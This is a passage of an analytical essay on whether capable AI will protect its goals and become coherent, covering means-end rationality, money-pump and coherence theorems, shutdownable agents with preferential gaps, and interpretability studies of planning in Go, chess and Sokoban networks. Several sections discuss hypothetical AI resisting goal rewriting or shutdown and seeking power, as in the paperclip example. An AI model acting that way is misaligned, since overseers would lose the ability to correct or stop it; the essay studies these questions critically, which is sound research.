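Marian predicts correctly, but she still violates the wide reading. She intends to paint the wall, believes that she must press the button today, and does not intend to press it, which is the combination that the wide reading forbids. If she had given up the goal before deciding about the button, she could have left it alone without being incoherent.

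Critics make much the same point by locating Marian's failure at the moment she decides not to press. An agent is means-end irrational when she neglects the necessary means to her end, whether or not the end comes about for other reasons. If a neighbour painted the wall blue, Marian's decision would still have been poor. If she did everything she could and a storm knocked the wall down, she would not have been irrational.

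Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it applies to ordinary means. If the only paint shop shuts tonight, Marian has to buy paint today, even though she would not fail to paint the wall until tomorrow. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Any failure caused by giving up a goal comes after the person has given it up, when the goal is no longer hers.

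The reason for this exception seems to excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her house to go to her sister and knows she must sign a will, but keeps putting it off and dies. When the house goes to someone else, she no longer has any goals, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has. But she plainly neglected the means while she wanted the end. One could reply that dying is different from abandoning a goal, but Marian was supposed to be excused because nobody still had the goal, and that is also true here.

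The argument is stronger for an agent that drops its goal all at once. Such an agent never has the goal while refusing the means, so it complies with the wide-scope requirement throughout. An agent could therefore abandon a goal without being means-end incoherent, which may surprise readers of Bostrom. But this is little help in predicting what an agent would do, because something still has to cause the change. If the agent uses that same goal to decide whether to drop it, as a realistic agent does, it will usually keep it.

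Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who takes one more day off each morning may never finish a book, although no single day off would have prevented it. Marian may go wrong over the two days in a similar way, but the idea fits gradual drift better than her case, because her last chance to press the button is a definite moment. An agent that cut the weight it gives to paperclips by 1% a day, always for some small benefit, would give them less than 3% of the original weight after a year.

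Doody (2019) offers an explanation of why some sequences of choices seem irrational even if no norms apply across time. People want to tell flattering but plausible stories about their lives, and a sequence that seems irrational includes some action that serves this aim poorly. This explanation might fit Marian, who would have trouble making a good story out of half a blue wall. It doesn't obviously extend to AIs, since an AI need not care what story it can tell about itself.

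### What the goal determines

In Everitt and colleagues' model, judging the future by the present goal is part of the optimizer. The hedonistic and realistic agents can have the same utility function but use different formulas to turn it into choices. Tarsney's analysis makes the related assumption that the agent will keep maximizing the same utility function, and calculates the value of a future choice on that basis. Tarsney also treats expected utility maximization as an assumption about instrumental rationality, and explicitly not about the content of the agent's final goals.

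*The Veto Variable* (2026) puts more weight on the goal, arguing in a discussion of shutdown that an agent's persistence is "supplied by the goal itself". If a goal requires a certain period of operation, shutting the agent down earlier must reduce how far it achieves the goal. The same argument could apply to rewriting. If the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible over both days, then 20 paperclips are better than 10, and an agent that prefers the rewrite because it scores 110 is not really maximizing that total.

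This seems right about what the goal implies. But *The Veto Variable* also needs a premise about the agent rather than the goal, that the agent treats the shortfall as a loss. Engel found the same gap in Carroll's dialogue, between what is best and what an agent does. So a goal can imply that protecting it would help achieve it without determining whether the agent will protect it.

A constitutivist might answer that an agent has a lasting goal only if it judges the future by its present objective. Anyone who uses "goal" in this stricter sense has to show that an AI has one before predicting that the AI will protect it.

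The content of the goal matters too. Some goals apply only while the agent has them. Wanting to drink when thirsty gives a person no reason to stay thirsty. Similarly, an agent might want never to fall short of 10 paperclips on a day when it wants paperclips. It would have no shortfalls whether it kept or dropped the goal. Southan and colleagues' standard treats other goals in much the same way, by not counting a failure against an agent that has given up the goal.

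Bostrom's own account of intelligence allows for an agent that wants paperclips but does not care about those lost after it stops wanting them. He discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, and grants that this man could be flawless at instrumental reasoning. The paperclip agent would be odd in a similar way, and it could be just as intelligent.

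A short horizon also removes the reason to protect a goal. If only today counts, the agent in the paperclip example gets 10 paperclips either way and is indifferent. The objective might give points only for today's paperclips, or the planner might look no further than tonight. Lengthening the planner's horizon would make the agent protect its goal only in the second case.

Most agents will also have more than one goal, and something that serves one goal need not serve the whole set. We therefore need to know what the other goals are and how much weight they have. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which cites Southan and colleagues among the critics of instrumental convergence, raises this difficulty for arguments about self-preservation, and it also applies to protecting a goal. An agent that wants paperclips but cares more about accepting its engineers' corrections may let them rewrite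 the paperclip goal.

To predict that an AI will protect its goal, we have to assume that the goal concerns the future, that the AI judges that future by the goal it has now, that it foresees how rewriting the goal would change what it does, and that none of its other goals outweighs the reason to resist. Greater intelligence makes the foresight more likely but does not guarantee the other conditions.

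Developers have commercial reasons to build agents that come close to meeting these conditions. A company that gives an AI a week-long project wants it to keep working towards the intended result, and not to swap the project for an easier one partway through. But an agent could stay on task from habit, without ever comparing futures in which it keeps its goal with futures in which it loses it. Such an agent might work steadily all week and still not resist when an engineer changed the project.

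## What exploitation arguments show about capable AI

An agent can work steadily on a project and still have inconsistent preferences about how it should turn out. Many writers on AI expect capable systems to lose such inconsistencies, because a series of trades can lead an agent that has them into a sure loss. Omohundro relied partly on this argument when he predicted that very different designs would all become rational. The argument concerns consistency among preferences, so it doesn't directly address an agent that fails to take the means to its ends, but the practical regress still limits what the argument can predict.

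### Paying to go in a circle

The traveller with circular preferences prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Lisbon. Suppose she will pay €1 to exchange a ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Lisbon and pays a dealer €1 to exchange it for one to Oslo. She then pays him €1 to exchange Oslo for Rome, and another €1 to exchange Rome for Lisbon. She has a ticket to Lisbon again and is €3 poorer. If her preferences stay the same, the dealer can repeat the trades.

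Philosophers call this a money pump. Every exchange gave her a ticket she preferred to the one she had, but no set of scores could describe her preferences, because Lisbon would have to score higher than itself. If she had ranked the three cities consistently, she would have stopped paying after at most two exchanges.

The usual alternative to such preferences is expected utility maximization. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

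L is at least as good as M exactly when E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)].

The proof builds the utilities out of the preferences. Suppose a second traveller satisfies the axioms and likes Lisbon best and Oslo least. We can give Lisbon a utility of 1 and Oslo 0. To find Rome's utility, we offer her a choice between Rome and a lottery over Lisbon and Oslo, and vary the chances until she is indifferent. Continuity guarantees such a point exists. If she is indifferent when the chance of Lisbon is 70%, Rome's utility is 0.7.

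Now suppose she has an even chance of Rome or Oslo. By independence, we can replace Rome with the lottery she considers equally good, which gives her a 35% chance of Lisbon and a 65% chance of Oslo. The whole lottery is therefore worth 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0.

She need not have the number 0.7 in her head or calculate any averages. If we doubled every utility or added 10 to each, the new numbers would describe the same preferences. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who approves every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000. If no option falls in between, a price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as a price of $590,000, and he may never let himself think of a price at all. Saying that an agent can be represented as maximizing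 utility therefore describes a pattern in its preferences and leaves open how it works inside.

### The case for expecting coherence

Robert is also the best example of why money pumps matter even to people who never meet a dishonest dealer. Suppose he wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He spends $1 million on a liver transplant that will save one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three. If he had bought the machine instead, he would have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over.

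Yudkowsky generalizes from such cases. If no single price per life fits Robert's choices, he could have saved more people with the same money, though options too large for the remaining budget complicate this slightly. He loses lives even though nobody is cheating him, because he has a limited budget and several ways to spend it. Any agent with limited resources is in a similar position.

The argument also applies to agents that value more than one thing. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than making no trades, no matter how she values oranges relative to apples.

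A different argument applies to uncertain outcomes. Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, an experiment in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second implies 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), or u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m), which contradicts the first.

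These preferences can lead to a sure loss. Suppose a switch is set to the certain million, but a coin toss will first decide whether there is any prize. Before the toss, a man with the usual preferences has a 50% chance of $1 million, and he pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble, which gives him a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands in his favour, he can now have a certain million, so he pays another penny to switch back. He ends up two pennies poorer than if he had left the switch alone, or one penny poorer if the coin goes against him.

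An agent that made a plan before the coin toss and kept to it would pay only once and take the gamble. It would avoid a sure loss, but it would have to accept a gamble it would have refused if offered without the toss. The argument for the independence axiom therefore assumes that an agent makes a new decision at each step. Writers on AI were still debating the axiom in 2026, and some suggested dropping it to see what theory would result, as geometers once did with Euclid's parallel postulate.

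Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. His weaker, more plausible claim about advanced AI is that if people can't catch a powerful system wasting what it wants, it will look to them as if it has consistent preferences. It might still go in circles too subtle for anyone to notice. Apparent consistency would be enough for many predictions, provided we know what the system wants and can tell what would count as waste.

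### Coherence about distant outcomes

Two essays from 2024 strengthen the argument by leaving out dealers. In Wentworth's *Coherence of caches and agents*, an agent has a number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. Only the final number counts. From 23, for example, the agent can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23.

The agent can plan by keeping a table with the value V(n, t) of having each number n at each turn t. A correct table must satisfy conditions such as

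V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)},

because the value of 23 on turn 5 is the value of the best number it can lead to on turn 6. If every entry satisfies its condition and the values for the last turn match the scores, an agent that always moves to the number with the highest value will get the best final score possible.

The conditions depend on which moves the game allows, not on what the final numbers are worth, so an observer can detect an error without knowing the agent's goal. If V(23, 5) is 60 and the four entries it depends on are 40, 45, 50 and 55, at least one of these values is wrong. Wentworth suggests that people's learned values go wrong in this way when they pick up a slogan such as "spreading the word about X is very important" and value spreading the word whether or not it serves anything else they want.

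Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers only behaviour and does not use the table. We ask whether an agent's policy in a world without chance is optimal for some way of valuing the final state. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in state 1, it ends there although it could have reached state 2, and if it starts in state 2, it ends there although it could have reached state 1. Both choices can be optimal only if the two states are equally good. The same holds for every other pair, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good.

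According to the theorem, this happens exactly when a policy's inconsistent choices link all the final states together. Wentworth and Lorell expect a version of it to hold for agents that are only approximately optimal. But their proof fails if the agent is uncertain what state it is in, as any real agent would be.

Whether an agent counts as coherent also depends on what we assume it values. A museum might want a robot that leaves every exhibit where it finds it. This behaviour is not the best way to bring about any particular arrangement, so under the theorem it is incoherent about final states. But the robot has a sensible aim, which is for the exhibits to end the day where they began it. If the description of each state included the morning's arrangement, the robot's choices would be coherent.

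### Behaviour that always fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general form of this problem in 2018. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. The first premise relies on a utility function that rewards whatever the agent does, the same kind that made Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap a perfect maximizer.

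A dealer couldn't exploit a robot whose motors twitch at random, because the robot has no preference among tickets and no interest in keeping its money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore limits the arguments to creatures that have preferences and might make choices that thwart them.

Even an agent with preferences may care about more than where it ends up. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a 2021 essay by Katja Grace, describes an imaginary airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger who paid to travel and return home. The passenger isn't worried, and neither was Hubin's Arnold when he paid for his tour of the spa.

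Wentworth and Lorell think that people who raise the triviality objection usually misunderstand coherence, though they make an exception for Shah. They take coherence to be about whether a system maximizes utility over something specific, such as the final state of the world. In their toy world, most policies would not be optimal for an arbitrary list of final values, and some are optimal only for the trivial list.

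Others reply that training would remove strange preferences for going in circles. If developers score a system on what it achieves, a system that spends half its time undoing its own work will score badly. This seems right for most of the tasks that companies pay for, but it relies on a fact about training, and Shah's point was that such facts don't follow from the mathematics. He accepts that there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but denies that coherence theorems are among them.

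Grace defends a more modest role for the arguments. They can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Suppose there are twenty ways to revise a system, and pressure to avoid waste makes developers slightly more likely to pick the five that make it pursue outcomes more consistently. Over many revisions the effect could be large, even though the other fifteen remained possible every time. The size of the effect depends on whether the system already has preferences about outcomes, because without them there may be nothing for the pressure to make consistent.

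### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenged an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI had often claimed that certain theorems show an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them has this conclusion.

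The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms with utility functions and does not involve losses. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments, the betting equivalent of money pumps, do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to connecting losses with expected utility, since it proves that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

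An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered two things. Thornley's example is a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can describe them, because it would have to assign the egg and the album equal numbers, and the added dollar would then make the egg's number larger.

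A gap seems to make her exploitable. Suppose she has the egg and swaps it for the album, which she doesn't consider worse. She then swaps the album for the same egg with a small scratch, which she doesn't consider worse than the album. She ends up with a scratched egg when she could have kept the unscratched one.

But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. She has given up the perfect egg, so she would refuse the scratched one and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. The rule also protects her from every money pump designed to exploit the gaps in her preferences.

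Following the rule requires remembering what one used to own. A woman who inherited the album and never owned the egg could accept the scratched egg without breaking the rule, but a woman who had owned the egg could not, even with the same preferences and the same offer. An expected utility maximizer that cares only about what it ends up with would have no use for a memory of what it used to own.

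In the comments on Thornley's essay, Shah replied with a small theorem of his own. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches can drain its money, then its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that having no cyclic preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. They largely agreed on the substance, including that the complete class theorem assumes completeness, but continued to disagree about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had just left out an assumption.

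Gaps in an agent's preferences matter in practice because designers might want them. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes agents that have preferences between courses of events of the same length but no preference between a shorter and a longer one. If shut down at noon, such a cleaning robot might prefer to have cleaned six rooms rather than four, and if shut down in the evening, ten rather than eight, but it would have no preference between the two shutdown times. The aim is to make the robot useful while it runs without giving it a preference for staying on. If exploitation arguments established completeness, designers could expect any sufficiently capable agent to lose these gaps.

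### Whether exploitation is worth avoiding

The argument for continuity, which rules out giving one outcome absolute priority over the rest, is weaker still. An AI that puts avoiding one particular harm absolutely before everything else would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that harm, and also to remove a risk of one in a trillion. This may be foolish, and an AI that took such a rule literally might never do anything useful. But the AI doesn't suffer a sure loss, because its penny buys a slightly lower risk of the harm, which is its highest priority.

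Some philosophers also doubt that a capable AI would remove every inconsistency that could in principle lead to a loss. The dealer in the first example needs to know the traveller's preferences, have the right tickets and meet her often enough to make the scheme worthwhile. If no such dealer exists and nothing else leads her around the circle, she loses nothing. Even perfectly coherent preferences wouldn't protect her from every loss, since a dealer could still sell her a forged ticket.

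Successful organizations tolerate circular preferences. Suppose three partners vote on where to open an office. One ranks the sites X, Y, Z; another ranks them Y, Z, X; and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies still vote, presumably because such circles rarely cause trouble and voting has other advantages.

Greater intelligence could also make consistency harder. An agent that distinguishes 10 options has 120 groups of three in which its preferences could be circular, while one that distinguishes 1,000 has about 166 million. If checking a decision costs 5 cents of computing time and saves 1 cent on average, a competent agent will skip the check.

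Wentworth and Lorell would answer that the world constantly offers choices, so incoherence can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. But this argument still concerns the choices an agent actually faces. It supports predicting that a capable AI will be roughly coherent where incoherence would often waste a lot of resources, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim about how such a system would look to us. It gives much less support to predicting that the AI will satisfy every axiom across all the lotteries anyone could describe.

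### What a proof does to the traveller

Suppose the traveller reads these arguments and agrees with all of them. She now knows that the dealer can take her money indefinitely, but she still prefers Oslo to Lisbon, so she pays when he offers her the ticket.

If she would rather have Lisbon and €10 than Lisbon and €7, her preferences give her grounds to object to losing the €3. But they also favour each exchange when it comes, and pointing out the conflict doesn't settle which preference she will act on. We could give her a further preference for having consistent preferences, but unless something in her uses it to revise the others, she will still buy the same three tickets, much as Achilles' reader accepted every premise but drew no conclusion from them.

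Thornley notes that philosophers usually use money pumps to conclude that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI use them to conclude that advanced systems will satisfy it. The traveller may well be irrational by the philosophers' standard. But to predict that she will change, we need something that would cause her to, and the proof would do so only if she is already disposed to respond to it.

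The same is true of Wentworth's table. The entry of 60 for the number 23 is wrong, which anyone can see from the four entries it depends on. It will stay at 60 until some process compares the entries and changes one.

### Three routes to coherence

Engineers can design an agent to be coherent. If it gives each option a single number and always picks the highest, it can't have circular preferences among those options, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. The agent doesn't need to check millions of groups of three options for cycles. If each number is an average of fixed utilities over outcomes, weighted by consistent probabilities, the agent will also satisfy independence.

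This route assumes that engineers can write the scoring procedure and that it controls what the agent does. If both hold, it can make the agent almost completely coherent, but only about what the scores cover and only while the scores stay fixed. Stockfish might rank one move above another after a second's search and reverse the order after a minute. Its ranking at each moment is consistent, but someone who recorded its choices at different search times could find circular preferences. Engineers have no comparable set of scores for everything people might ask a language-model agent to do.

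Selection could produce coherence without anyone designing it. A training algorithm strengthens behaviour that scores well, and customers drop products that waste their money. This works only if incoherence lowers the score or loses customers in situations that actually arise, and if the selection process can find a more coherent alternative.

How often those situations occur matters a lot. Suppose a circular preference loses an agent 3 points out of 100 each time it affects a run. If it affects every training run, the pressure to remove it is strong. If it affects one run in 10,000, the average loss is 0.0003 points, and random variation in scores will probably hide it. Omohundro's bird kept attacking the shiny bumper for much the same reason. Selection should therefore produce good coherence in common situations where incoherence loses many points, and perhaps very little in rare ones.

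Training also selects against losses, not against violations of the axioms. The woman with the album and an expected utility maximizer may both avoid every loss that training can measure, and if so, training doesn't favour the maximizer. The museum robot would also do well if its developers scored it for leaving things alone. We can infer that selection produces agents that maximize expected utility over final states only if we assume that the score rewards final states and that the alternatives do worse.

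The remaining route is that an agent that is already partly coherent corrects itself, as Omohundro expects. It must notice the loss, trace it to its own preferences, care enough to change them and be able to do so. An agent with Wentworth's table might have a routine that works backwards from the last turn and replaces each entry with the highest value reachable from that entry. That routine would make the whole table coherent but leave the last turn's values unchanged.

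Preferences are harder to correct when none is clearly the mistaken one. The traveller could break her circle by reversing any of her three preferences. Suppose she stops preferring Oslo to Lisbon and ranks Lisbon first, Rome second and Oslo third. Her later self will pay €1 to exchange Oslo for Lisbon, which by her present preferences is paying for a worse ticket. She may think this is worth it to get rid of the dealer, or she may prefer to keep her preferences and avoid him. An agent can be expected to correct its preferences as far as it thinks worthwhile, and the result will depend on which preferences it uses to judge the others.

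The routes can also work together. Engineers might train a system that scores plans, selection might remove its most damaging inconsistencies, and the system might then find more of them by itself. AI could plausibly become much more coherent than people this way. But each step is a prediction about engineering, training or the system's abilities, and evidence could support or undermine each one separately.

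### What coherent agents want

Coherence leaves the content of an agent's goals almost entirely open. There are six ways to rank onions, pineapple and mushrooms as pizza toppings without ties, and Yudkowsky says the argument doesn't determine which one to adopt. It also doesn't determine whether an AI should value human life, paperclips or neither.

Two AIs can satisfy all four axioms, and so have equally coherent preferences, even if one wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a hundred years and the other wants only to answer the question in front of it accurately, using only the computer it has been given. The second AI does not care what happens after it answers. The first has reasons to acquire factories and keep people from switching it off, but the second has no reason to do either once it has answered.

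If every action had a known result, the axioms about lotteries would hardly matter, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of results. Nobody could infer from such a ranking alone that an AI would try to take over the world. When results are uncertain, the axioms also describe how the AI will weigh chances, but the uncertainty doesn't change which results it ranks highest.

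To conclude that a coherent AI is dangerous, we need to assume at least that it cares about results in the wider world, that more power would help it get them, that it could obtain that power, and that none of its other values outweigh its reasons to do so. Companies' demand for agents that finish long projects gives the first assumption some support. The last assumption is easy to overlook because examples such as the paperclip maximizer involve an AI with only one value.

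A commenter on *Coherence of caches and agents* offered a more ordinary example: Bob wants to get out of debt but also wants to always act with honour and integrity. If each dishonest act counts as much to him as a million dollars of debt, he will refuse to clear a $50,000 debt with one small fraud and will keep paying in instalments. His preferences can satisfy every axiom, although someone who looked only at his final bank balance would think he had thrown away $50,000.

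## Where planning sits in game-playing networks

Games are a good way to test whether an agent's objective can be separated from its planner. The rules define winning, ratings measure how well a program pursues it, and programmers can often add or remove a search without changing anything else. Some programs have separate code for planning. Others play well without it, and researchers have looked inside a few of these for signs of planning.

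### The same network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, keeps the two apart by design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both. It tries out lines of play, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

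Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average forecast for the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is how often the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and the search has tried the first three times and the second once. The bonuses are then equal (0.6/4 and 0.3/2), so the search picks the move with the better average. The program ends up favouring the moves it has tried most.

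The fully trained program had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues also entered the bare network in the tournament, where it played the move it gave the highest probability and was rated 3,055. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Both players used the same weights, which had been trained to win, and differed only in how they chose a move.

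The bare network could still forecast the winner, but nothing used the forecast. This fits the view that pursuit must be built in. Yet 3,055 is a strong rating, just below the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 with a search of its own. The bare network owed much of its strength to past searching. After games that the program played against itself, the training algorithm adjusted the network to reduce

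(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a term that keeps the weights small. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, π is the set of move probabilities the search produced, and p is the network's own set. The second part is smallest when the network picks moves as the search would. Each round of training therefore turned some searching into habit, and the next search started from a better habit.

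In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated the chess play of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program. Each program played using only its move probabilities, using only its forecasts, and using an intermediate-sized search of 400 simulations.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Forecasts only | With search |
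|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Playing by forecasts means comparing the positions one move ahead, so even that very small planner added more than 100 points. The gains shrink as search increases. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network that rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

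Programmers can also keep the search and replace the network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) did this with Leela, which gained over 100 points at each of three time limits.

### Search turned into habit

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to eliminate the search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a short program scores each legal move with the network and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

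The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. It could not have done this by memorization, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. As with an endgame table, the network's scores already contain most of the planning. This supports the view that the dividing line can move, and it supports reading the architecture claim as being about dispositions rather than search components.

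When Stockfish's search found a forced checkmate, it also found how many moves the checkmate would take. Ruoss and colleagues left this out of the scores and recorded every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so a checkmate in three moves and one in five looked the same. The network also has no memory of its previous moves. In a won position, it could switch from one winning plan to another and eventually draw or even lose, even though each move might be fine by itself. Endgame tables that list the distance to the win avoid this problem. Ruoss and colleagues instead used Stockfish when the five best moves all scored above 99%, so their program did rely on a little search to finish its games.

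The rating of 2895 also needs care, because the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs online. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament the network was again rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores was rated 2711. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, partly because nobody has tested them at the slow time limits of classical tournaments.

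Later networks are stronger at playing without search. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, their network was rated 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when a program compared its forecasts one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2299. These ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), which measures strength against Stockfish, rates Ruoss and colleagues' three networks between 2403 and 2584, with the middle-sized one highest.

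Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe and colleagues' network on forced checkmates. It solved 99.9% of those that took one move, 77% of those that took four and 58% of those that took five. A full search to the necessary depth would find all of them. Extra training on puzzles raised the network's accuracy on a general puzzle set from 93.9% to 96.8%, but lowered its rating in whole games by about 258 points.

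### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A network that runs without an external search may still plan internally. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in planner or explicit model of the game. But it carries information from one step to the next and runs three rounds of internal computation before each action.

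Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained probes to read these directions from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for each square. These probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, the readings from the network map the route the agent is going to take.

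The maps changed as the agent computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes the agent dropped an obvious but blocked route and found a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that runs from both ends at once. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest, because it comes from examples.

The researchers edited the maps to test whether they guide the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then changed the stored numbers so that the map ruled out the short route and pointed to the start of the long one. When they edited the agent's own route, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Redirecting a box worked in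 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. After these rounds, the map predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. The extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when the maps became accurate, and it would not have helped an agent that acted from fixed habit.

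This is good evidence that training can build a planner that the reward function does not contain, as the practical regress allows. But the edits changed the agent's plan without changing its aim. It still put the boxes on the targets, though by a worse route. The experiments did not test for an explicit objective inside the agent, so they leave open whether it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense.

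### Look-ahead that Leela does not always use

The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network without its external search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not, and asked whether Leela's first move depended on the move it would make after the opponent's reply.

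Leela's network stores a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on the square where the follow-up move would land had an unusually large effect, enough on average to cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, that often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could read the follow-up move from the network with 92% accuracy. They claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they chose puzzles where it was likely to.

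*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued this work on the same network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then asked whether the look-ahead decides what Leela plays. They read off the move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final layer did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, most of which required a sacrifice. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found that the look-ahead was working much as usual.

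The later layers, however, favored safe moves. When the researchers altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 wrong answers but introduced 129 new ones, so the caution sometimes helped.

Sandmann and colleagues ruled out a faulty training objective as the cause of the mistakes. They ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, which they probably never did, the network would have learned to play that move. In 97% of cases, the network's forecast was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a few lines of code that compared the two positions would nearly always have picked the correct move.

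Unlike the conclusions of Yudkowsky's imaginary mind, Leela's look-ahead affects what it does, but a habit can outweigh the look-ahead. Finding a planner inside a network is therefore not enough to predict that the network will follow it. Adding a separate search helps, since the full Leela engine solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines one such lapse in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%, against 36% for a pawn capture. Suppressing one internal signal, which detects the pawn in front of White's own king, raised the checkmate's probability to 91%. Lin and colleagues think the network had overvalued defence. Such lapses must be rare, since the same network solved 99.9% of Miłosz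 and colleagues' one-move checkmates.

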